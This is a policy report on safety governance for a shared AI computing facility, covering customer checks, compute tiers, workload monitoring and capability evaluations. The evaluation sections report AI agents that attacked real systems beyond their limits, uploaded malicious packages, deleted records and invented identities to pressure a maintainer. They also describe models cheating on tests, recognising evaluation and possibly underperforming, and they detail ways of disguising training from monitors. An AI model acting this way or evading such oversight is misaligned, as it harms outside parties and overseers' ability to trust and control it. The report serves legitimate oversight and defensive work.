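A front company has genuine documents, but someone else controls it. Checks on its owners and funding can expose it, as can a request for far more computing time than its staff could use, but the people behind a careful front will have prepared for these checks. For large grants, the safety authority should also interview the technical team and visit the premises, because a fake research group is harder to maintain than documents.

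A customer may be who it claims to be and still resell its access to others. Egan and Heim recommend asking about anyone the customer sublets its computing power to. The pool could ban subletting in its contracts, but that would exclude companies that offer AI services to the public. Members that want those companies as users would have to require them to check their own large customers and open their records to the operator.

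An operator cannot wait for a court to decide before it asks a customer for better evidence, because establishing the facts can take a long time. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. Megaspeed also supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in South-East Asia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and NVIDIA stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and in November 2026 officials were still saying that crimes "may have occurred".

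Applicants can also divide one project among several accounts. Suppose four start-ups each request 40,000 hours. Each request fits within the 50,000-hour limit of EuroHPC's Fast Lane, but if one person owns all four companies, that person is requesting 160,000 hours. The operator should therefore add up the hours in its register of grants by beneficial owner as well as by laboratory.

The pool's own register of users can't show what computing power they rent elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes this point about know-your-customer schemes in general, since a customer refused by one provider can split the work among others. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total computing use to the US government or approved auditors twice a year, and share information with one another. Egan and Heim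 warn that US competition law may restrict such sharing between companies. Governments have more freedom to arrange it by treaty.

### Objections to the checks

Privacy is a serious objection. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an assessment by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, that know-your-customer rules for cloud providers are incompatible with other rules, including privacy rules. Heim and colleagues reply that providers already hold much of the information needed for these checks, because they use it for billing and other purposes, and that they can identify customers and measure their use without reading confidential data.

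That reply is stronger for companies than for people. Egan and Heim's checklist includes the home addresses, birth dates and government identity numbers of owners and key staff, which a thief could misuse. The pool could let D's office keep these documents and send the operator only the result of the check, while giving the operator a right to inspect the originals. The operator would then hold less personal data but would have to trust D more. For a large request, the operator should see the documents itself.

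Discrimination by nationality is harder to avoid. The checklist records nationality and lists a director's affiliation with a research institution in a "country of concern" as a possible sign of risk. This can harm scientists who left that country years ago. NAISS's approach is fairer because people can change their employer or location more easily than their citizenship. It is not completely neutral, since an affiliation may reflect where somebody was born. CSC excludes people affiliated with organisations "operating in countries subject to sanctions", which is so broad that, read literally, it could include an aid agency.

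A supplier's government may still demand that users be screened by nationality, as the US government did in June 2026. The pool could record citizenship for such an emergency but keep it from the people who approve projects. Staff could then obey a binding order without letting nationality influence ordinary decisions. Refused applicants would also need to be told why, unless an investigation required secrecy. They would need a way to correct a mistaken match with a sanctions list.

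The burden on small users is easier to reduce. Egan and Heim chose a high threshold partly so that only large customers, who could afford the checks, would face them. A shared facility needs a lower threshold, but it can still accept a university login as proof of identity from someone who wants to use one chip for a few days. It can also verify an organisation once and use the result for all of that organisation's projects until the next check. Start-ups would gain most from this single check, because they have no university to vouch for them and often no lawyer to fill in the forms.

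The strongest objection is that the checks will catch few of the people who could do serious harm. A biologist with a respected employer and a clean record would pass them all and could still misuse a model. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss smaller, specialised models, including some that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and they leave those dangers to other safeguards. There is also little evidence yet on how often identity checks at a computing centre prevent misuse, since full schemes are rare.

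Heim and colleagues point out that identity records also link computing use to real people, which helps investigators after an incident. Users who know this may be less willing to take risks. The records also let an operator suspend one group without suspending the others. These benefits justify modest checks on every user and thorough ones on large requests, but not approving a dangerous project because its leader has a good reputation.

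## Sorting requests by risk and watching what runs

An identity check shows who is asking for machine time but not whether the project is dangerous. The operator also has to sort requests into risk tiers so that it can spend its limited review time on the few that need it. Four features help it choose the tier: how much computing the work needs, what it is about, which model it starts from, and what the user plans to do with the result. After approving a request, the operator has to check that the user runs the work it approved.

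### Turning machine time into FLOP

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives two ways to estimate the size of a training run. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation, the share of peak speed the chips achieve in practice (typically 20 to 60 per cent).

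At the 40 per cent rate already assumed for the example pool, an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes 10²⁵ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸), or about 6.9 million accelerator-hours.

| Size of the run | Accelerator-hours | Time on the whole example pool | Time on 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 69,000 | 1.7 hours | 42 minutes |
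| 10²⁴ FLOP | 690,000 | 17 hours | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | 7 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | 72 days | 29 days |

These times assume that every chip operates continuously. At the pool's usual 85 per cent availability, the 10²⁵ FLOP run would take eight and a half days.

Tiers have to apply to national shares as well as common projects, or they would miss some of the largest runs on the machine. A grant of 50,000 accelerator-hours, the limit of EuroHPC's Fast Lane, provides about 7 × 10²² FLOP. If members divide time by payment, Country F gets 13.5 million hours a year, enough for nearly two runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the weather centre's formula, F would have enough for three and a half.

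The second method calculates compute from the size of the model and its training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word in the training data). Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 4.4 million accelerator-hours.

Erben and colleagues recommend asking developers for both estimates. They would treat a tenfold difference as evidence of false reporting, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a user could hide a second run as large as the declared one. An operator can detect this more easily than a distant regulator because it can measure utilisation on its own machines.

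The number format also affects the calculation. Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and some developers now train that way. A skilled team that used 8-bit numbers and reached 60 per cent utilisation would get 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second from each chip and finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.3 million chip-hours. An operator that wants to catch every such run should closely review any request for at least 2.3 million chip-hours, a third of the standard figure.

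### The thresholds in European law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The EU amended the act in July 2026 but kept this figure, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

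Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" against attack. A university that trained such a model in a shared facility would depend on the operator for much of that protection.

A lower figure determines which models count as general-purpose at all. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Two Fast Lane grants would be enough to reach that level. The developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although some open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement. The 10²³ figure comes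 from non-binding guidelines, and the Commission allows exceptions above and below it.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. There is still no official technical standard for compliance, and *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

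A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues want the EU to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ too, because they think the lower figure catches too many older models and would overwhelm the regulator. They also propose reviewing the threshold twice a year.

The example pool has less reason to raise its threshold. At most 39 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP fit into the 270 million hours that its members share each year, so the safety authority could examine every one. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, it would examine no more than three.

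The pool also needs its own rules because the AI Act applies to the developer that puts a model on the EU market, not to whoever rents out the chips. A user from a member country outside the EU might have no duties under the act. If the members developed a model together and released it under the facility's name, the facility would probably be the responsible developer.

### Why compute alone misleads

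Compute thresholds let outsiders check a developer's estimate without seeing the model. But Erben and colleagues find that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, and say they would have given different advice a year earlier. A facility that sorted requests only by size would miss four kinds of dangerous project.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, is the most obvious. Tülu 405B is a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model from Meta that took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Erben and colleagues calculate that one later stage, in which the developers taught the model to prefer better answers, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 80,000 times less. That is about 350 accelerator-hours, less than 1 per cent of a Fast Lane grant. The model's average test score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but the average would not matter to a user who wanted help with pathogens,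 and Erben and colleagues warn that such methods can improve particular abilities much more.

European law exempts most fine-tuning from a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model behind Tülu, that would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 9.3 million accelerator-hours. If the original figure is unknown, they can use a third of the legal threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 2.3 million accelerator-hours. The Commission sensibly wanted to spare small companies paperwork, but a facility that copied the rule would allow almost every attempt to make an open model more dangerous.

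In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities with relatively little computing. Tülu's developers collected answers from a pool of other models and had another capable model grade them. Tülu's computing total doesn't include the training of those models. Erben and colleagues would leave that computing out because nobody can measure how much each model contributed, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list generating synthetic data among the activities that count. An operator can at least ask which models produced an applicant's training data.

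Better algorithms and data make a fixed compute threshold less strict every year. OLMo 3.1, for example, came close to Grok 4 on several benchmarks despite being a far smaller model. Some new methods also distort the count of operations. BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with simpler operations, used 9 to 39 times less energy for its arithmetic than ordinary models. A meter that counted only conventional operations would make a BitNet model look much smaller than it was. Erben and colleagues point out that companies have so far used such savings for larger runs, so the most capable models still tend to be the largest. This is less reassuring for a shared facility, whose users may only want last year's best model at a tenth of the cost.

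Developers can also shift computing from training to inference. OpenAI's o1 model improved its answers by working on each problem for longer, and DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of R1's compute to teach it to reason after the main training. Users can similarly run a finished model many times and keep the best result. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token. At the same efficiency as training, a 50,000-hour grant would let a 70-billion-parameter model produce about 500 billion tokens. Inference usually uses chips less efficiently, but even a tenth of that output would allow a very long search for flaws in other people's software, with no training involved.

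### Building the tiers

The size of a request should include all the hours used to train the model at the facility, including those from earlier grants. Otherwise a user could split a large training run into ten grants of 50,000 hours, each starting from the weights saved at the end of the last. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that jobs from apparently separate customers may belong to one actor, who could run them one after another or at the same time. The operator should ask where the starting weights came from and add the hours used to train them to the owner's total in its register.

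A run's subject matter should count toward its risk level even when the run is small. The council could keep a list of sensitive subjects, such as genetic data on dangerous pathogens and records of successful cyberattacks. The list needs to be fairly precise, because if it included all of biology, specialists would spend their time reviewing requests about crop yields and hospital scans.

The operator needs to measure the starting model's ability as well as its size. An external study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining a model's scores on several public tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and comparing the result with the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses. A facility could call any model that scores above the reference "strong". It would have to replace the tests as models reached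 top marks, and a small model that was unusually good at one dangerous task could still score below the reference.

Plans to release a model matter because nobody can recall published weights. However, publishing a model adds little danger if a stronger one is already free to download, so the tier should depend on how the model compares with those already available. The number of likely users also matters, and a Commission study proposes it as a sign of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*.

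A promise to keep a model private should not put a request in a lower risk tier. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI found that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš argues that the AI Act may apply to such models even if they are never released.

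The table shows how the example pool might combine these features. No existing facility uses these tiers. A request goes into the highest tier for which it meets any condition.

| Tier | Conditions | Checks before the start | Checks during the run | Longest wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 50,000 hours, and none of the conditions below | Identity; short questionnaire | Scheduler logs; occasional workload classification | 4 working days, then an automatic start unless a reviewer objects |
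| 2 | 50,000 to 2.3 million hours; or further training of a strong model on confidential data; or over 10,000 hours of inference with a strong model | Technical staff compare the plan, the data and both FLOP estimates | Continuous metering and classification | 10 working days |
| 3 | 2.3 to 6.9 million hours; or sensitive data; or a plan to publish weights stronger than any already public | Specialist review; agreed plan for capability evaluations | As in tier 2, plus tests of saved versions of the model | 20 working days |
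| 4 | Over 6.9 million hours or 10²⁵ FLOP; or a strong starting model combined with sensitive data or the removal of safeguards | Written safety case; approval by the safety authority | As in tier 3, plus independent measurements and inspections | 40 working days |

The university's request for two million hours for a drug-discovery model falls in tier 2 because of its size. If the training data cover dangerous pathogens, the request moves to tier 3, and if the university also starts from a strong open-weight model, it moves to tier 4. A points system that averaged the four features would be worse, because a request's small size could offset its dangerous subject.

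A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a project is acceptably safe. Belfield notes that nuclear power stations already need one and suggests the same for large training runs. Forty working days is a long wait, but preparing a large run also takes months. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know a model's design and the amount of training data one to three months before training begins. The safety authority could start its review then, while the team is still running small experiments, and check the final settings in the last week.

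Safety researchers who need to remove a model's safeguards would be driven away if they had to wait eight weeks for each small experiment. The safety authority could instead give a vetted team one approval for a year, limited to isolated machines and a fixed number of hours. It should also check whether applicants are describing their projects so that they just avoid a higher tier. For example, if a suspicious number of requests came in at 49,000 hours, it could examine a random sample of them in full.

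### Checking that a job matches its approval

Suppose a start-up has permission to run a finished translation model on 1,000 chips. It could use the same chips to train something else. The operator's first clue would come from the logs of its scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. These logs record who used how many chips, when, and how the chips were connected, and facilities already keep them for billing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, *Governing Through the Cloud* rated this kind of record as highly feasible to use. The logs reveal a project's size and timing, which a competitor might find useful, but not its content. They also cannot show what a job did with its chips, and the job's name is unreliable evidence because the user chooses it.

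Metering also measures how hard the chips worked. An H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic, power and communication with other chips. If the start-up's chips run at steady full power and constantly exchange data, they are probably training a model, because translation requests normally rise and fall during the day. The operator could also compare the metered FLOP with the approved total and warn the user at 80 per cent. However, the existing counters were meant for finding software faults, and anyone who controls the machine's basic software can alter the readings. Tamper-resistant meters built into the chip are still being researched. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

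Workload classification uses such readings to work out what kind of job is running. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine models of NVIDIA chip. They collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Their program distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy, without slowing the chips or reading users' weights, data or code.

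The method works because chips that are training a model must calculate how to change its weights as well as produce an answer, and this calculation takes about twice as much computing as the answer. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chips or mixing short bursts of training with long stretches of inference. When they tested the program on a disguise it had not seen before, it caught at least 99.6 per cent of the training spread over several chips. It did worst, at 43 to 87 per cent, on single-chip disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the program. The operator should therefore keep its own version secret.

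These results are very good, but the largest test used eight chips in one machine, while a serious run in the pool would use thousands. The program also raised false alarms in about 3 per cent of the half-minute periods without training. A chip running inference all day goes through 2,880 of these periods, so it could set off almost 90 false alarms. The operator should act only on a pattern that lasts for hours and appears on many chips.

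Some honest work will also be hard to classify. When developers teach a model to reason, the model spends much of the time producing answers, and the chips update its weights only occasionally. This closely resembles one of the disguises that Rahman and Tajdari tested. Checking the number format is simpler but even less reliable. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the format does not separate training from inference, because some developers now train in the low-precision formats that people associate with inference. Checking directly whether the weights in memory change would be more conclusive and, according to the same report, should be possible within three years.

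### Checking the operator

All these readings pass through software that the operator controls. That is acceptable when the suspect is a user, but not if the host state presses the operator to secretly train a model for its army, because the operator could then send the safety authority false readings or replay old ones.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a check that does not depend on the operator's software. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program used only the power signal to separate training, inference and non-AI work, with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. To test each disguise, they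 used a program trained on the others. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixed inference with small updates to a few of the model's parameters, 48 to 88 per cent of the time. That rose to at least 98 per cent after they added a rule to detect the brief drop in power during an update.

Nobody has yet shown that this works across a whole data centre, and the safety authority would need its own equipment and staff on the site. But it would need probes on only some of the chips. If it fitted probes to 400 of the pool's 40,000 chips, chosen at random, a secret run on 1,000 chips would use an average of ten chips with probes. A run on 100 chips would have a 63 per cent chance of using at least one. Inspectors would need to hide the probes or move them often so that the operator could not steer secret work away from them.

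Power readings can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and to reconstruct users' text. Their program worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, so the authority could collect less detail. They did not test whether this would stop such attacks. It would be safer to analyse the signal inside a sealed device next to the chip and send out only the result.

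Hardware attestation may eventually protect secrets better. A chip with this feature uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a report about the software it is running. The safety authority can then confirm that the report came from a real chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) attributes the same advantage to hardware-backed workload classification. In principle, a user could prove that a run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP without revealing anything else. The H100 can already sign reports, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that the protected mode did not yet cover jobs spread over many chips. Attackers have also repeatedly broken similar protections in ordinary processors.

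The same feature can make supervision harder. Its commercial purpose is to hide a customer's work from the machine's owner, so an operator that offers it may be unable to see what a job does. The pool could allow protected mode in tiers 3 and 4 only if the user agreed to send the safety authority the signed reports that the authority needs.

| Method | Available today | Not yet available | What it reveals about users |
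|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs | Chips, hours and connections for each job | A combined record across facilities | Size and timing of projects |
| Metering | Power readings and activity counters | Tamper-resistant FLOP meters on the chip | How hard the chips work; very detailed readings may reveal more |
| Workload classification | Separating training from inference in tests on up to eight chips | Proof that it works on thousands of chips and against new disguises | The kind of work, but not its content |
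| Hardware attestation | Signed reports from single chips | Proof of what happened in a large training run | In principle, only the fact that the user has to prove |

None of these methods can distinguish a model of harmless proteins from a model of viruses, because both involve the same arithmetic and look the same on a meter. Somebody has to examine the data to check the subject. In tiers 3 and 4, users could give the safety authority a list of their data files with a digital fingerprint of each, and let a specialist bound to secrecy read samples. The fingerprints would show whether a file had changed since the review, but not whether the user had trained on an extra file.

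To close that gap, researchers have proposed that developers regularly save the model's weights during training, along with a record of the data used. Inspectors would then repeat a few short stretches of the run and check that they get the same weights. No one has yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure, partly because inspectors and developers need a computer they both trust. A shared facility has an advantage because the safety authority could repeat the work on the chips already reserved for evaluators. If repeating one per cent of a run of 6.9 million hours were enough, the check would take 69,000 of the 30 million hours in the reserve.

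## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, which monitoring cannot show even when it confirms that a user ran the approved job. For large models, a single test before release would come too late. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, involved a model that OpenAI had never released.

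### A schedule for a large run

Suppose a company in country B trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 of the pool's chips. The run needs 6.9 million accelerator-hours, or about 34 days at the usual availability. The model's tests might follow this schedule.

| Stage | Who does the work | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, before training | The company writes it; the facility's evaluators check it | Design, description of the data, scores of small trial models | 10 working days, during the safety authority's review |
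| Checkpoint tests, at one-third and two-thirds of the run and after any later training stage | The facility's evaluators | A saved copy without safeguards, which they can question and train further | 3 days each, while training continues |
| Full test, when training ends | The facility's evaluators and an outside institute | The whole model, including its internal calculations | 20 working days |
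| Release test, before release or a major change | The facility's evaluators | The complete product, with its safeguards and tools | 5 working days, or a new full test if the change adds abilities |

The company trains small models by the same method and uses their scores to forecast the large model's score on each dangerous-capability test. If a checkpoint scores far above the forecast, people understand the model less well than they thought, and the full test should begin at once. Evaluators can also use the forecast to judge whether they need harder tests, which can take longer to build than the model takes to train. Checkpoints have to be scheduled by training stage as well as by FLOP count, because late stages that use little compute can add a lot of ability.

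*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only question the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, they can inspect and alter all its internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and suggest white-box access when a decision to deploy depends on the result, as it does in the pool's full test.

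Developers worry that giving evaluators deep access to a model will expose their secrets, and a skilled evaluator could use that access to reconstruct parts of the model. A shared facility can reduce this risk because the weights are already on its machines. Evaluators can work there without taking a copy of the weights, using temporary accounts that record everything they do.

Outside evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that they had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses, since they cannot build new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer test, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that the evaluators did not examine. The safety authority should therefore record a digital fingerprint of the tested weights and treat any weights that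 do not match it as a new model.

### What the EU's code of practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test models with systemic risk but gives little detail on how. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, provides it. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to developers of these models. Signatories must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must evaluate each model throughout its life, and will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk.

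Appendix 3.5 of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also requires independent outside evaluators. A developer can do without them if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Developers must give evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the code leaves largely undefined, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Developers must also guard against a model deliberately underperforming in a test and leave a safety margin for errors in their assessment, according to Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. They then submit a report on the risks, tests and safeguards before release and update it as risks change, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission cannot enforce the rules until August 2027 for models that were already on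 the market when the AI Act's duties began, as Hill (2025) explains in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The pool could write most of these duties into its contracts and extend them to smaller models in tiers 3 and 4. It should not copy the "similarly safe" exemption for models trained on sensitive data. That exemption relies partly on comparable benchmark scores, and a little extra training on pathogens might hardly change those scores. The other exemption would be unnecessary, because the facility could supply the evaluator.

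### How the tests work

Cyber tests are the most developed. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the evaluator hides a piece of information on a computer and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. A cyber range is a larger test in which the model has to get through a simulated company network in many steps. According to Computer Weekly's account of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in late 2025 completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from under 10 per cent two years earlier. One model completed a task that would require an expert with up to ten years' experience.

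Progress since then has outrun the tests. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

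| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. A set-up error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The result is therefore a better measure of the model's ability than of the public product's danger. Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000, but AISI and the security firm SpecterOps needed five months to design, build and secure the range. Two models have now solved it every time, so evaluators can no longer use it to distinguish a strong model from an even stronger one.

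Biological tests must be less direct, because nobody can safely ask a volunteer to make a dangerous virus. Evaluators start with exam questions that specialists find hard. They may then ask the model to plan an experiment or explain why one failed, and have biologists mark the answers. The most informative and expensive method is a controlled trial in which two groups of novices attempt harmless laboratory work, one with the model's help and the other with only the internet. The difference in performance between the groups is called uplift.

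Testing a model's safeguards is separate from testing its capabilities. OpenAI has worked with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, on attempts to bypass its protections against biological misuse, and says such work has led to real improvements. Safeguards are of little use once a user has the weights, so the facility's evaluators should concentrate on the model without safeguards.

Some developers leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. In October 2026 AISI found that this works well and selectively for open-weight protein models, but that further training may undo it. If the university wants to publish the weights of its drug-discovery model, evaluators should therefore try to restore the missing ability in a copy. Success would create a dangerous model, so they should do this only on isolated machines and delete the copy afterwards.

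Loss-of-control tests cover both what a model can do without permission and how readily it does so. To test ability, evaluators can break an escape into steps, such as leaving an isolated machine, renting a server and moving the model's weights there. AISI released a set of tests for self-copying in 2025 and another for breaking out of isolation in March 2026.

A model's tendency to use dangerous capabilities is harder to measure than the capabilities themselves, because it depends on the situation. Evaluators put the model in a simulation where breaking a rule would help it finish a task, and count how often it breaks the rule. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

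### What a test can miss

When a model completes a dangerous task, evaluators know that it can do at least that much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound on ability. Better prompts, better tools, further training or more computing might reveal more, so a failure shows only that the model did not complete the task under those conditions. AISI has shown that raising the limit on a model's computing changes both its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Evaluators at the pool should therefore allow at least as much inference as a determined misuser could afford.

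Tests can also miss a capability by chance. If a model can break into a network in one attempt out of 20, it has a 54 per cent chance (0.95¹²) of failing 12 times in a row. Evaluators who made 12 attempts would report more often than not that the model could not do it, but an attacker could keep trying. An attacker would need 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. At $168 each, these would cost about $10,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of a large training run. Repeating a trial with human volunteers that many times would not be feasible.

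Scores can also be too high if a model cheats, because getting the answer by a shortcut doesn't show the ability being tested. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations by July 2026. Somebody has to read the records of at least a sample of successful runs to check for cheating.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research reports that some recent models have said so in their written reasoning, and a good result means much less if the model behaves well only when tested. Charnock and colleagues mention this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. An ordinary test environment contains many clues. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an agent on an isolated machine identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite initial countermeasures. White-box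 access may help because evaluators can compare what the model writes with what happens inside it, but nobody can yet rule out deliberate underperformance.

Even a good test result goes out of date quickly. A model solved Zero Energy eight months after a model first solved the much easier range. An old model can also become more dangerous when somebody writes better tools for it. The pool could make approvals expire after six months for models that stay on its machines. An expiry date would achieve nothing for published weights, so evaluators should be stricter with those models and leave a wider safety margin.

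### When models under test attacked real systems

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Their instructions also did not specify which computers were part of the exercise.

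Mythos 5 went furthest, registering an account with PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and uploading a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped after identifying the accounts as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after failing to abort its task.

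Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had kept writing that the internet was simulated, but it later changed its view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added evidence that the systems were real. The model still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and concedes that its pre-release tests had not indicated anything so severe. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it has also given METR, an independent research organisation, wide access to investigate.

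The incidents were hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found three of them. It missed the January case, which staff found only in August while collecting records for METR. A wider search then started from about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident at the UK institute too, although there AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI shut everything down within an hour of the first alert, but the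 activity had begun three days earlier.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls and could resume most of its evaluations, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A similar failure could do more harm at a shared facility, because other users' data and models are in the same building. The facility's test area should meet at least the following requirements.

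| Requirement | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| No internet connection by default; staff copy in the tools a test needs | Agents used open connections to attack outsiders |
| Someone other than the builder checks the isolation before and during each test | Irregular's configuration mistake went unnoticed |
| Live monitoring that can block an action | General security monitoring raised AISI's alert only after three days |
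| Written limits, a solution within them and a way for the model to stop | Anthropic's prompts set no limits; some of AISI's wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
| Separate machines and accounts for each run, wiped afterwards | One agent at AISI left instructions and accounts that later agents used |
| No network link to other users' machines, and passwords that expire quickly | An agent that escapes could reach the rest of the facility |

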